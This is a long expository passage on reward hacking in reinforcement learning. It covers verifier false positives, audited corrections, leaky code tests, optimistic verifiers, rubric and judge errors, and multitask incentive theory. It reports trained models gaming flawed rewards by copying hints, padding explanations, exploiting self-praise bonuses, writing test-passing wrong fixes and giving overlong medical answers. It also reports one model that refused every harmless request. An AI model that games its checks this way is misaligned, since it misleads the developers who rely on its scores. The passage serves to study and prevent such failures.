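Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, divide a model's answers into correct answers, false positives and rejected answers. (RLVR is short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer and that training moves in tiny steps, each in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. The share of accepted answers then never falls. But q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, can go either way. It grows when this sum is positive:

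(h − g) · (g − n) + q × |h − g|²

Here g, h and n are directions in which training could move the model's parameters. Moving along g makes correct answers more likely, along h false positives, and along n rejected answers.

Moya and colleagues call the term with q hack bias and the other term leakage. Hack bias is never negative, and it reflects how false positives that are already common earn more of the reward and so have more influence on the next update. Leakage is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones favours false positives even more. Learning to use the required format might have this effect if the false positives pass on format alone. Leakage can also be negative and counteract hack bias.

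Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt. It writes the correct one 20 per cent of the time, a false positive 40 per cent and a rejected one 40 per cent. In the simplest kind of model, with one adjustable parameter per answer, hack bias is 4/3 and leakage is −1, so the false positive becomes more likely relative to the correct answer. If the percentages for the correct answer and the false positive were swapped, hack bias would be 2/3 and the correct answer would become relatively more likely instead. Large networks are less predictable because all their answers depend on the same parameters.

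In simulations where the verifier initially accepted two-thirds of answers, the reward always rose. Correctness also rose when 10 per cent of accepted answers were wrong at the start, but it rose and then fell when 30 per cent were wrong, and fell from the beginning when half were.

### What the training record hides

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone is not enough for a developer to notice this, even though it contains every prompt, answer, reward and parameter update. Their argument applies to the earlier request for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, which the verifier tests on inputs 0, 1 and 10. Answer A computes the numbers correctly. Answer B returns the right values for those three inputs and wrong values for all others. Answer C fails a test.

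| Answer | Reward | If A and B are right | If only A is right | If only B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| B | 1 | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| C | 0 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Training uses only the rewards, so with the same random choices it produces the same record in all three cases. We cannot tell from the record whether false positives exist, because it is the same whether A and B are both right or only A is.

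Even a developer who knows that one of two accepted answers, A and B, is wrong cannot tell from the record which one it is. A method that always picks B as the wrong answer fails when the wrong answer is A. No method, including picking at random, can have an error rate below one half in both cases.

No correction based only on the record is sure to reduce false positives without losing correct answers. Making B rarer removes false positives if only A is right, but correct answers if only B is right. Collecting more verdicts from the same verifier does not help.

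Any programmer can see that only A is right, because programmers know what Fibonacci numbers are. This doesn't contradict the proofs, which cover only methods that use the training record alone. A person who reads the verifier's code and knows the task has information that the record lacks.

A KL penalty uses no information about correctness, so it holds back moves towards correct answers as well as moves away from them. If the KL divergence from the starting model is 0.02, for example, the share of false positives (wrong answers that the reward accepts) can have changed by at most 10 percentage points. That limit is reassuring only if the starting model rarely produced false positives. The penalty on large gradients that Ackermann and colleagues found effective also uses no information about correctness, so it may work on particular tasks but cannot guarantee that training moves the model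 towards correct answers.

### Correcting training with audited answers

Moya and colleagues then add audits. During training, someone labels a random sample of the accepted answers as correct or wrong. If each accepted answer has a one-in-four chance of an audit, each false positive found counts four times to account for those nobody checked. An algorithm uses these labels to estimate which change to the parameters would make false positives more likely. It removes the part of this change that would affect the overall acceptance rate, and training then moves the parameters in the opposite direction to what remains. Acceptance keeps growing as before, so any fall in false positives has to come with a rise in correct answers.

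The researchers tested the method on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table and write out the resulting 12 digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt included a hint with those two digits right and others wrong, so the model could pass by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and wrong answers.

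| Training | Audits per run | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Verifier's reward only | 0 | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With correction, every accepted answer audited | 293 | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With correction, a quarter audited | 72 | 99.5% | 95.2% |

A simpler correction, which did not protect the acceptance rate, ended about as well, with 98.4 per cent correct under full auditing, but it improved more slowly. After five of the 20 rounds, it had reached 65.6 per cent on a separate set of prompts, compared with 85.0 per cent for the full method.

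These conditions were favourable because the labels were always right, every accepted answer had a chance of an audit, and nearly all the false positives probably came from one trick. In this task the developer could also check all 12 digits of every answer. The correction is more useful when it is impractical to check every answer properly.

### Training on a leaky test suite

Moya and colleagues planted the flaw in their verifier. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied flaws already present in a widely used set of programming tests. Zhang preregistered the experiment, writing down the main comparisons and thresholds before seeing the results.

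Zhang trained small models to write short Python programs for 250 tasks from the public collection MBPP. In one version of the training, a program earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per task. In the other, it had to pass a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Both versions used the same tasks, random seeds and number of training steps (400). Zhang ran each version five times on each of three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

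Before training, each model wrote 16 programs per task. Zhang then measured each task's leakiness, which is the fraction of programs passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. Leakiness predicted well which tasks would later reward false positives.

| | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between leakiness and false positives in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
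| Extra false positives on leaky tasks, as a share of rewarded programs | 44 points | 46 points | 34 points |
| False positives that were truly wrong | 48% | 45% | 63% |

The last row is below 100 per cent because the extra tests also have faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs. Some were correct programs that a faulty test had rejected, and others had failed on inputs the task did not allow or had run out of time. The estimate of 48 per cent has a wide 95 per cent interval, from 36.4 to 60.5, because the errors cluster in a few tasks.

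The Qwen models trained on the original tests received 8.4 points more reward than those trained on the extra tests. But they scored only 0.20 points lower on 292 new tasks, and the true loss is unlikely to exceed 0.75 points (the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent interval). For the other two models, the loss also stayed within the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance.

The loss was probably small because the models did not learn any new way of passing the tests. About 15 per cent of Qwen's rewarded programs were false positives, and this share hardly changed during training. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 of the truly wrong programs were different, and the models had written the same kinds of wrong output before training. In the digit puzzle, by contrast, more than half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, and copying the hint worked on every prompt.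 Li and colleagues found that shared errors do more harm than scattered ones, so we would expect this difference.

Zhang's results cover only small models, short programs and short training runs. Zhang extended the training to 800 steps for DeepSeek and Llama and found no growth in false positives, but the Llama test had a 63 per cent chance of missing a rise of four points. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a study that found a larger loss, in which making half of the training verifiers too permissive lowered true capability by 7 points.

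### Verifiers that score too high

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) introduces a task in which a program can compute the true reward exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request based on ten facts, such as the user's role and the tool requested. A model has to explain the decision by citing the facts that led to it. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of facts, so a program can work out exactly which facts mattered. An explanation scores well if it cites enough facts to settle the decision and few irrelevant ones.

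They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on several flawed versions of this reward and recorded the true score without using it for training. Before training, they also tested each verifier on pairs of sample explanations to see how often it preferred the worse one, counting ties as half. The true score started at 0.73.

| Verifier | Prefers the worse explanation | Reward at the end of training | True score on new cases |
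|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Cannot tell some similar facts apart | 3% | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Ignores irrelevant facts | 13% | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Misreads each fact 15% of the time | 14% | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Checks only that the facts settle the decision | 21% | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Checks only the decision | 50% | 1.00 | 0.71 |

A verifier that checks only whether the cited facts settle the decision will accept an explanation that cites all ten facts. The model therefore learned to pad its explanations, and in one run the average number of facts cited rose from 5.1 to 8.6. Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if, like this one, it scores explanations above their true value on average. The verifier that checked only the decision failed because nearly every explanation earned full marks at once, which left the model nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps.

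Random misreading did about as much damage as the check that encouraged padding, but it was easier to notice because the reward was also low. With an optimistic verifier, a developer would have seen an almost perfect reward while the explanations got worse.

After adjusting for steps in which the model learned nothing, Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same rate of wrong preferences. A second set of runs with different software gave a ratio of 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The size of the damage did not replicate. For the check that invited padding, it was about 0.22 in the first set of runs and between 0.02 and 0.10 in the second, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They advise developers who cannot avoid bias to choose a verifier that scores too low.

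### Repairing an explicit rule

When an audit finds an error in a program, the developer can often trace it to a particular line or a missing test. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) demonstrated this with deliberately faulty verifiers. One maths verifier took the first number in an answer as the result and accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Once it required a marked final answer, it accepted 28, and with a stricter comparison of numbers it accepted none. A verifier for tool calls, the structured requests that a model sends to other software, at first accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls. Adding five checks reduced this to zero, and checking the values in each call made the largest difference.

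These zeros apply only to the wrong answers that Ray had generated. Stricter checks can also have drawbacks. Ray compared two existing maths verifiers on 100 answers, and the stricter one avoided ten false positives but could read only 76 of the answers, while the other could read 90. The stricter verifier rejected none of the correct answers in this set, but Ray warns that an overly strict one can.

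Each repair removes more errors when the errors are concentrated in a few tasks. In Zhang's experiment, 18 of the 250 tasks produced about half of all false positives, although some of those false positives came from faults in the extra tests.

Real software projects are harder to repair. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks that ask a model to fix a real bug, each with a set of tests and a reference fix known to work. Rajan asked language models to write wrong fixes that would still pass the tests, then ran them to check whether they behaved differently from the reference. When shown part of the reference fix, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22 per cent of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 58 per cent. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32 per cent. Some differences in behaviour may be harmless, and counting only those on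 inputs that the bug report mentions lowers the 58 per cent to 22. An audit that finds few errors may therefore only show that the model searching for them was weak.

Rajan also had a language model write new tests to block the wrong fixes. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the reference fix, so they would have rejected correct work. A language model judge rated seven of eight faulty tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The repair process worked much better on a training set where Rajan had found 324 wrong fixes that passed their tests. For 290 of them, it produced a test that the reference fix passes and the wrong fix fails.

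### What an audit needs

Rajan's audits were cheap. Checking the 49 tasks cost about $14 in language-model fees, and testing 873 training examples cost about $46. Careful repair by people costs far more. The maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 of the remaining tasks and found wrong fixes that passed the tests in 23 of them. One of these fixes was supposed to rewrite queries but was only a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

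The low fees depend on existing reference fixes. Without such a source of truth, an auditor can show that two rules disagree but not which one is wrong. An imperfect source can also mislead. Zhang first estimated that 69 per cent of the false positives were truly wrong, but the estimate fell to 48 per cent as the audit found more faults in the extra tests.

A language model can supply some of the missing judgement. Zhang had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model than the ones in training, rate programs by reading them without running them. It rated the correct program higher in 89 per cent of random pairs of one correct and one wrong program from a small model, but in 62 per cent of such pairs when it had written the programs itself. A different company's model did no better on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programs, so their errors may simply be harder to see.

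### Auditing a learned reward model

A developer can also test a learned reward model on sample answers before training. Arunkumar and colleagues ran such a test, though only after training, on a language model that picked out the facts each explanation cited. It ranked the worse explanation higher 9 per cent of the time, and its scores tended to be slightly too low. The model they trained with it reached a true score of 0.87, the same as with the exact reward, though they tried this only once.

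*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, 2025) tests reward models more exhaustively, using ten open models to score every possible single-token reply (a word or part of a word) to questions about values. Models trained for similar purposes gave quite different scores. They overvalued common tokens, were sensitive to how a question was framed, and in some cases showed biases about particular groups of people. But the test can cover every reply only when replies are very short, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token replies. When the reward is a short program, a person can often work out from the code how it will score answers that nobody has tried.

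Statistics can reveal other biases. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.49 between answer length and score in a standard reward model. A developer can't fix such a bias by correcting a line of code. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a second model to explain the scores, uses its explanations to look for likely biases, and then trains the reward model further on examples chosen to counter them. That extra training can also change the scores of answers unrelated to the bias, so the developer has to test the whole reward model again after each repair.

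## Do written rubrics keep the advantages of simple rules?

A rubric puts part of the reward back into words that people can read and edit, but the rest still depends on how the judge, usually a language model, applies the rubric.

### From criteria to a score

The most common formula turns the judge's verdicts into a number as follows:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

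*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting too quickly can harm the patient.

In an invented example, answer A calculates a dose of 780 from the patient's values, describes the acidosis as severe and warns about overcorrection, but then recommends the full 780. Answer B just recommends 150 and explains why a partial dose is safer at first.

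| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 over four hours | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 4 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps to 780, then notes the lower dose | 3 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | 2 | Yes | No |
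| Does not recommend the full dose without mentioning the risks | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | 23 in total | 11/23 = 48% | 10/23 = 43% |

Answer A scores higher although it recommends five times the right dose. A doctor could find this flaw by reading the rubric, because the correct dose carries less than a quarter of the weight. Raising that weight from 5 to 10 would put B ahead, with 54 per cent to A's 39 per cent.

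The judge's behaviour is harder to predict. The fourth criterion has two requirements, and A meets only the first. A lenient judge might give A credit anyway, which would raise its original reward to 61 per cent. An outsider with the list of verdicts can recompute the total and see where an answer lost points, but can't tell from the rubric whether the verdicts are right.

Each rubric in the medical dataset that Gunjal and colleagues built is short enough to read, but nobody is likely to read the complete reward. The dataset has about 20,000 questions, each with its own rubric, and about 155,000 criteria altogether. A language model wrote the rubrics with the help of reference answers.

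### What rubrics improved

OpenAI used a similar method to teach models when to refuse a request. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wrote simple statements about an answer, for example that it contains a short apology or criticises the user. A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers added a weighted sum of about 20 such inputs to the score from a learned reward model for helpfulness. Fitting the weights took a couple of minutes on a laptop.

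They compared this method with one that used only the helpfulness score and another that used a reward model also trained on human safety ratings. Members of the research team graded the answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Training reward | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
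| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The written rules' small lead over the helpfulness score is within the margin of error. The benefit was clearer on 790 unsafe requests from another source, where an automated filter rated 95.9 per cent of answers safe with the rules and 73.7 per cent without them.

In the first attempt, the human ratings also included too few examples of bad refusals. This flaw was hard to see in advance, and the researchers discovered it only after training, when the model refused every harmless request in the evaluation. A written rule against refusing harmless requests penalises each such refusal directly.

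The rules still needed a capable judge. The largest judge classified 93.6 per cent of statements correctly and the smallest 43.8 per cent. Models trained with smaller judges refused more harmless requests. Mu and colleagues warn that explicit rules are harder to write for subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay.

Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics for open questions in medicine and science, and compared them with a judge that scored each answer from 1 to 10 without one. The best rubric method did up to 31 per cent better in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7 per cent better on a multiple-choice science test.

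In that method, the judge read the rubric and gave a single overall score. This worked better than the weighted sum, but it leaves an outsider with no list of verdicts from which to recompute the score. Using the same general criteria for every question would be much easier to audit, but it worked less well than writing a separate rubric for each one.

### When the judge is wrong

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the judge's errors from flaws in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model four times, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in each of two fields, medicine and science. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same rubrics to the same answers but had no influence on training.

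On answers from the starting model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of criteria in medicine and 76 per cent in science. The strong judge agreed on 92 per cent in both. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
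|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The medical model trained with that judge rose from 21.4 to 29.3 per cent on HealthBench by step 200, then slipped to 27.7, while the one trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise in rejected criteria under the weak judge. The researchers ran each setting only once. The panel also makes mistakes, although its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with each other.

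Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds, which the bicarbonate rubric can illustrate:

- **Partly met (36 per cent).** The judge credits a criterion with several parts when the answer meets only some of them, such as showing the steps to 780 but leaving out the lower dose.
- **Never stated (35 per cent).** The judge infers something the answer does not say, such as the reason for a partial dose when the answer only gives the dose.
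- **Too loosely matched (29 per cent).** The judge accepts a related point in place of the required one, such as a general remark about acidosis instead of the meaning of the base deficit.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. A stronger judge therefore seems to make fewer errors without changing which kinds are most common.

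Judges can also reward features that no criterion mentions. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by giving a bonus for a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a particular word. The model being trained learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 steps. It tended to learn this sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. With the same rubrics, training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 when there was no bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 when there was a bonus for self-praise.

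Developers can look for such failures during training. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that compares early and late answers, using the prompts, rubrics and total scores but not the hidden bonus. In five of the six runs, it placed the start of the exploitation within 16 steps of the reference point, and in the sixth it was 82 steps late. Moya and colleagues' proof about training records does not rule out such detection, because the agent also has information about what a good answer looks like.

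Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

### When the rubric is wrong

A strong judge does not help if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model before and after training with the strong judge. The frontier judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent when they did not. The judges' average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed.

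| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Factual correctness | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Conciseness | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Relevance | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 4.9 | 3.9 |

About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9 per cent rewarded them for being accurate or for leaving something out. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and longer answers met more criteria but also contained more false claims. (The next section explains why training tends to neglect qualities that the reward does not measure.)

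This evidence is correlational, and the judges' instructions may have affected the result. Judges were told to score a long answer with several errors lower than a short, accurate one. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it favours the starting model's shorter answers.

The way a rubric combines its criteria matters too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model trained to maximize a weighted sum of medical rubric criteria. Its score on detailed criteria like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one that the answer should not bury its advice to seek care.

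The researchers then kept every criterion word for word and changed only how the criteria were combined. When they gave credit for a group of criteria only if an answer met all of them, they recovered a third of the loss. Shortening the answers by 42 per cent recovered almost none of it. Missing criteria therefore explain only part of the loss.

The bicarbonate rubric shows how grouping works. Under the weighted sum, explaining the partial dose earns 4 of the 23 points even if the dose is wrong. If the dose and the explanation are grouped, a response earns 9 points only when it gets both right, and otherwise earns none of them. For a model that gets the dose right one time in ten, a good explanation is worth only 0.9 points on average, so it can no longer make up for a wrong dose.

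The researchers' full method also cancels the credit for a group if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The damage also depends on the subject, since judges without a rubric preferred the trained model in writing and dialogue.

Grouping several requirements into one criterion makes the judge check them all at once, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often give credit when only some are met. Splitting the criterion into parts makes each verdict easier, but under a weighted sum, an answer can then earn credit for the easy parts while skipping the hard one.

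A developer can test for bad incentives before training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescored them. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, while rewording an answer without changing its meaning raised it by about 1.

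### Do more criteria help?

Gunjal and colleagues found a modest benefit from including more than the essential criteria. A model trained on only the essential criteria scored 34.9 per cent on HealthBench, while one trained on the full rubric scored 37.2 per cent. Removing the criteria about common mistakes made no difference. The researchers suggest that language models struggle to write such criteria because they have to predict which mistakes the model in training will make.

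Adding criteria to a rubric does not help if one of them rewards a false answer. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied documents could not answer. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the documents gave no such figure and reported no trials of the drug for preventing infection. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that awarded 20 of 100 points for answering 0.0 per cent, on the grounds that there were no trials. An answer that claimed this figure scored 100, while an honest answer saying that the documents gave no basis for a figure scored 36. Anyone who read that criterion carefully could have seen the mistake.

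Qin and colleagues tested rubrics from 11 models on 150 such questions. Another model read each rubric and tried to write a dishonest answer that scored at least as well as an honest one. It succeeded on 8 to 26 per cent of the questions, depending on which model wrote the rubric. On the 45 hardest questions, it never succeeded against rubrics based on a prepared list of permitted and prohibited claims.

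The exact rates are uncertain because a language model also decided which answers were dishonest. For one set of 45 answers, changing that model raised the success rate from 33 to 76 per cent. The attacker could also read the rubric, whereas a model in training usually has to find the rubric's flaws by trial and error.

Developers can use the same kind of attack to repair a rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, and a separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds the valid criteria intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

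One example is a question about the capital of France. The first rubric checked only that the answer named Paris, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia earned full marks. The repaired rubric also checked the location.

On one set of answer pairs, the better answer scored higher in 62 per cent of pairs before repair and 74 per cent after. The average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. Repair worked better when a model wrote an actual bad answer than when it only described possible defects. Accuracy across nine test sets was 77.1 per cent with the full method, 71.7 with descriptions only and 70.1 with no repair.

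Yang and colleagues also trained three models on the repaired rubrics and got the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing rubrics, though some leads were small. Another approach, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), leaves out some criteria at random during training.

### Finding out whether the rubric or the judge is at fault

A developer can tell judge errors from rubric errors by scoring the trained model's answers again. If a stronger judge using the same rubric scores them much lower, the training judge is at fault. If the stronger judge confirms the score but people who have not seen the rubric prefer the model's earlier answers, the rubric is probably at fault. In the bicarbonate example, the lenient judge's 3 extra points for Answer A are a judge error, but A's lead of 11 to 10 under a strict judge comes from the rubric.

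A reader can find flaws in a rubric's text, such as a false criterion, too little weight on the correct dose, or no reward for accuracy. To find out whether the judge credits things an answer never said or rewards self-praise, the developer has to check the judge's verdicts on real answers, and keep checking as training changes those answers. Where code can check a criterion, such as whether an answer lists exactly five artefacts, the developer can avoid the judge's errors by using a program for that part of the reward.

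## Why do simple rules fail on work with many aims?

A reward can score everything it covers correctly and still make a model's work worse, because training draws effort away from whatever the reward leaves out. Training on the medical rubrics in the previous section drew effort away from accuracy and brevity. Economists call this the multitask problem, in which an agent divides effort among several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them.

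### Why a fixed wage can beat a bonus

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to drill the basic skills in the tests at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

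The model shows when the critics are right. Suppose the tests measure basic skills perfectly and nothing measures the other skills, which teachers teach to some extent anyway. The best bonus for a unit of effort on basic skills is then

B₁ − B₂ × d

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on basic skills and on other skills, and d is the effort on other skills that a teacher gives up for each extra unit on basic skills. If both kinds of teaching are equally valuable and an extra hour of drill displaces half an hour of the rest, the bonus should be half of what the hour is worth. If it displaces a full hour, there should be no bonus, however accurate the tests are.

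Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are costly and completion dates are easy to check. Nobody can measure a builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and a bonus for speed would draw time away from both. They prove that a fixed price is best if the job is worthless without this unmeasured care, if the builder can freely shift time between speed and care, and if the builder will do some work without a bonus. A pretrained model roughly meets the last condition, because it writes passable answers before receiving any reward.

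Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes organisations that pushed hard on a partial measure. The bank Wells Fargo tracked its branch managers' sales daily, and some managers opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank earned about $2.6 million from these accounts and paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, an investigation found cheating on the 2009 tests at 44 of 56 schools.

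In both cases people raised the measure through work that was worth nothing. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that contracts based on such a measure generally fall short of the best possible result, even if the agent does not mind risk, and that the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the goal. Suppose a measure adds up real work and manipulation, and each costs the agent half the square of the effort. A bonus rate of *a* produces *a* units of each. The real work is worth *a* and the total cost is *a*², so the surplus is *a* − *a*². At the full rate of 1, the surplus is zero. At a rate of 1/2, it is 0.25, half of the 0.5 that a measure of real work alone would allow.

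With costs of this kind, a principal can reach a share of the possible surplus equal to cos²θ. Here θ is the angle between two arrows, one showing how each activity affects the measure and the other how it affects the goal. In the example the angle is 45 degrees, so the share is one half. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) distinguishes this mismatch, called distortion, from risk, which comes from random noise in the measure. Distortion is the more serious problem in training, because random verifier errors mostly slow learning.

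### Two qualities and one score

Suppose a model's answers should be accurate and clear, and both qualities matter equally. The model has one unit of effort to divide, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split gives the best total, 2 × √0.5 ≈ 1.41.

Suppose the reward scores only accuracy. Let λ be the share of the model's motivation that comes from the score, and suppose the rest matches what the developer wants. The model then maximises √a + (1 − λ)√c, where a is the effort on accuracy and c is the effort on clarity.

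| Motivation from the score | Effort on accuracy | Effort on clarity | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| A quarter | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Half | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| Nine tenths | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| All | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A weak incentive does little harm. Increasing the incentive from zero to a quarter raises the score by 13 per cent and lowers the true value by 1 per cent. Increasing it from half to nine tenths raises the score by 11 per cent but lowers the true value by 18 per cent.

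The table leaves out the usual reason for an incentive, which is to increase total effort. If half of the motivation comes from the score, total effort would have to grow by 11 per cent to make up for the bad split. If nine tenths comes from the score, it would have to grow by 67 per cent.

If the developer could also score clarity, with the right weight, the true value would return to 1.41 at any λ. But a poor measure of clarity can be worse than none. Suppose the new check rewards padding, which is worthless but responds to effort in the same way. With nine tenths of the motivation coming from the score, adding this check lowers the true value from 1.09 to 0.82. Reducing the score's share of the motivation to a quarter, without adding a check, would have raised the true value from 1.09 to 1.40.

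### Does coverage shrink as tools multiply?

The λ in this example comes from *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026), which applies the multitask model to AI. The paper assumes that work has several qualities, that evaluation covers only some of them, that the AI responds to evaluation, and that its effort is limited. It proves that, under these assumptions, the AI never puts more than the optimal effort into an unscored quality, and that the total value is below the optimum.

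Their distortion index divides the weight that drives the model's behaviour by the weight that the developer would want:

λ × r/w + (1 − λ) for a scored quality

1 − λ for an unscored quality

Here r is the quality's weight in the reward and w is its true weight. If λ is 0.5, accuracy has an index of 1 and clarity has an index of 0.5. If human raters like agreeable answers so much that a reward model gives agreeableness three times its true weight, agreeableness has an index of 2, and the trained model will tend to flatter. A developer can estimate r by making small changes to answers and measuring how the score changes, w by asking experts, and λ by comparing the model's behaviour with and without evaluation.

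Whether a quality gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other qualities. The index is therefore useful for ranking qualities, but its level can mislead. According to Wang and Huang, a scored quality gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1. But in the example, lowering accuracy's weight in the reward to 0.9 gives it an index of 0.95, and it still gets 78 per cent of the effort instead of the ideal 50.

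For agents that use tools, Wang and Huang also assume that each tool brings at least one new quality, such as whether the agent uses it correctly, and that a fixed fraction of all pairs of tools brings another, such as whether the agent passes results properly from one to the other. If every pair interacts, 10 tools bring 55 qualities and 100 tools bring 5,050. With five checks per tool, coverage falls from 91 to 10 per cent. They prove that coverage falls towards zero if the budget for checks grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

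Wang and Huang's assumption that a fixed fraction of tool pairs interact is doubtful. If each tool interacts with about six others, however many tools there are, there are only four qualities per tool, and five checks per tool are always enough. Wang and Huang defend their assumption by ruling out the case in which no tools interact, but this doesn't rule out the case in which each tool interacts with a few others.

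One check can also cover many interactions. Running a finished program tests every earlier step that affected its output. Similarly, a single score can guide every quality that changes it. In the example, a score equal to accuracy plus clarity leads the model to the best possible split, which contradicts Wang and Huang's reply that a single score controls only one dimension of quality, however complicated the evaluator is. The difficulty is that an end-to-end check may miss some qualities altogether, such as whether the agent deleted files along the way.

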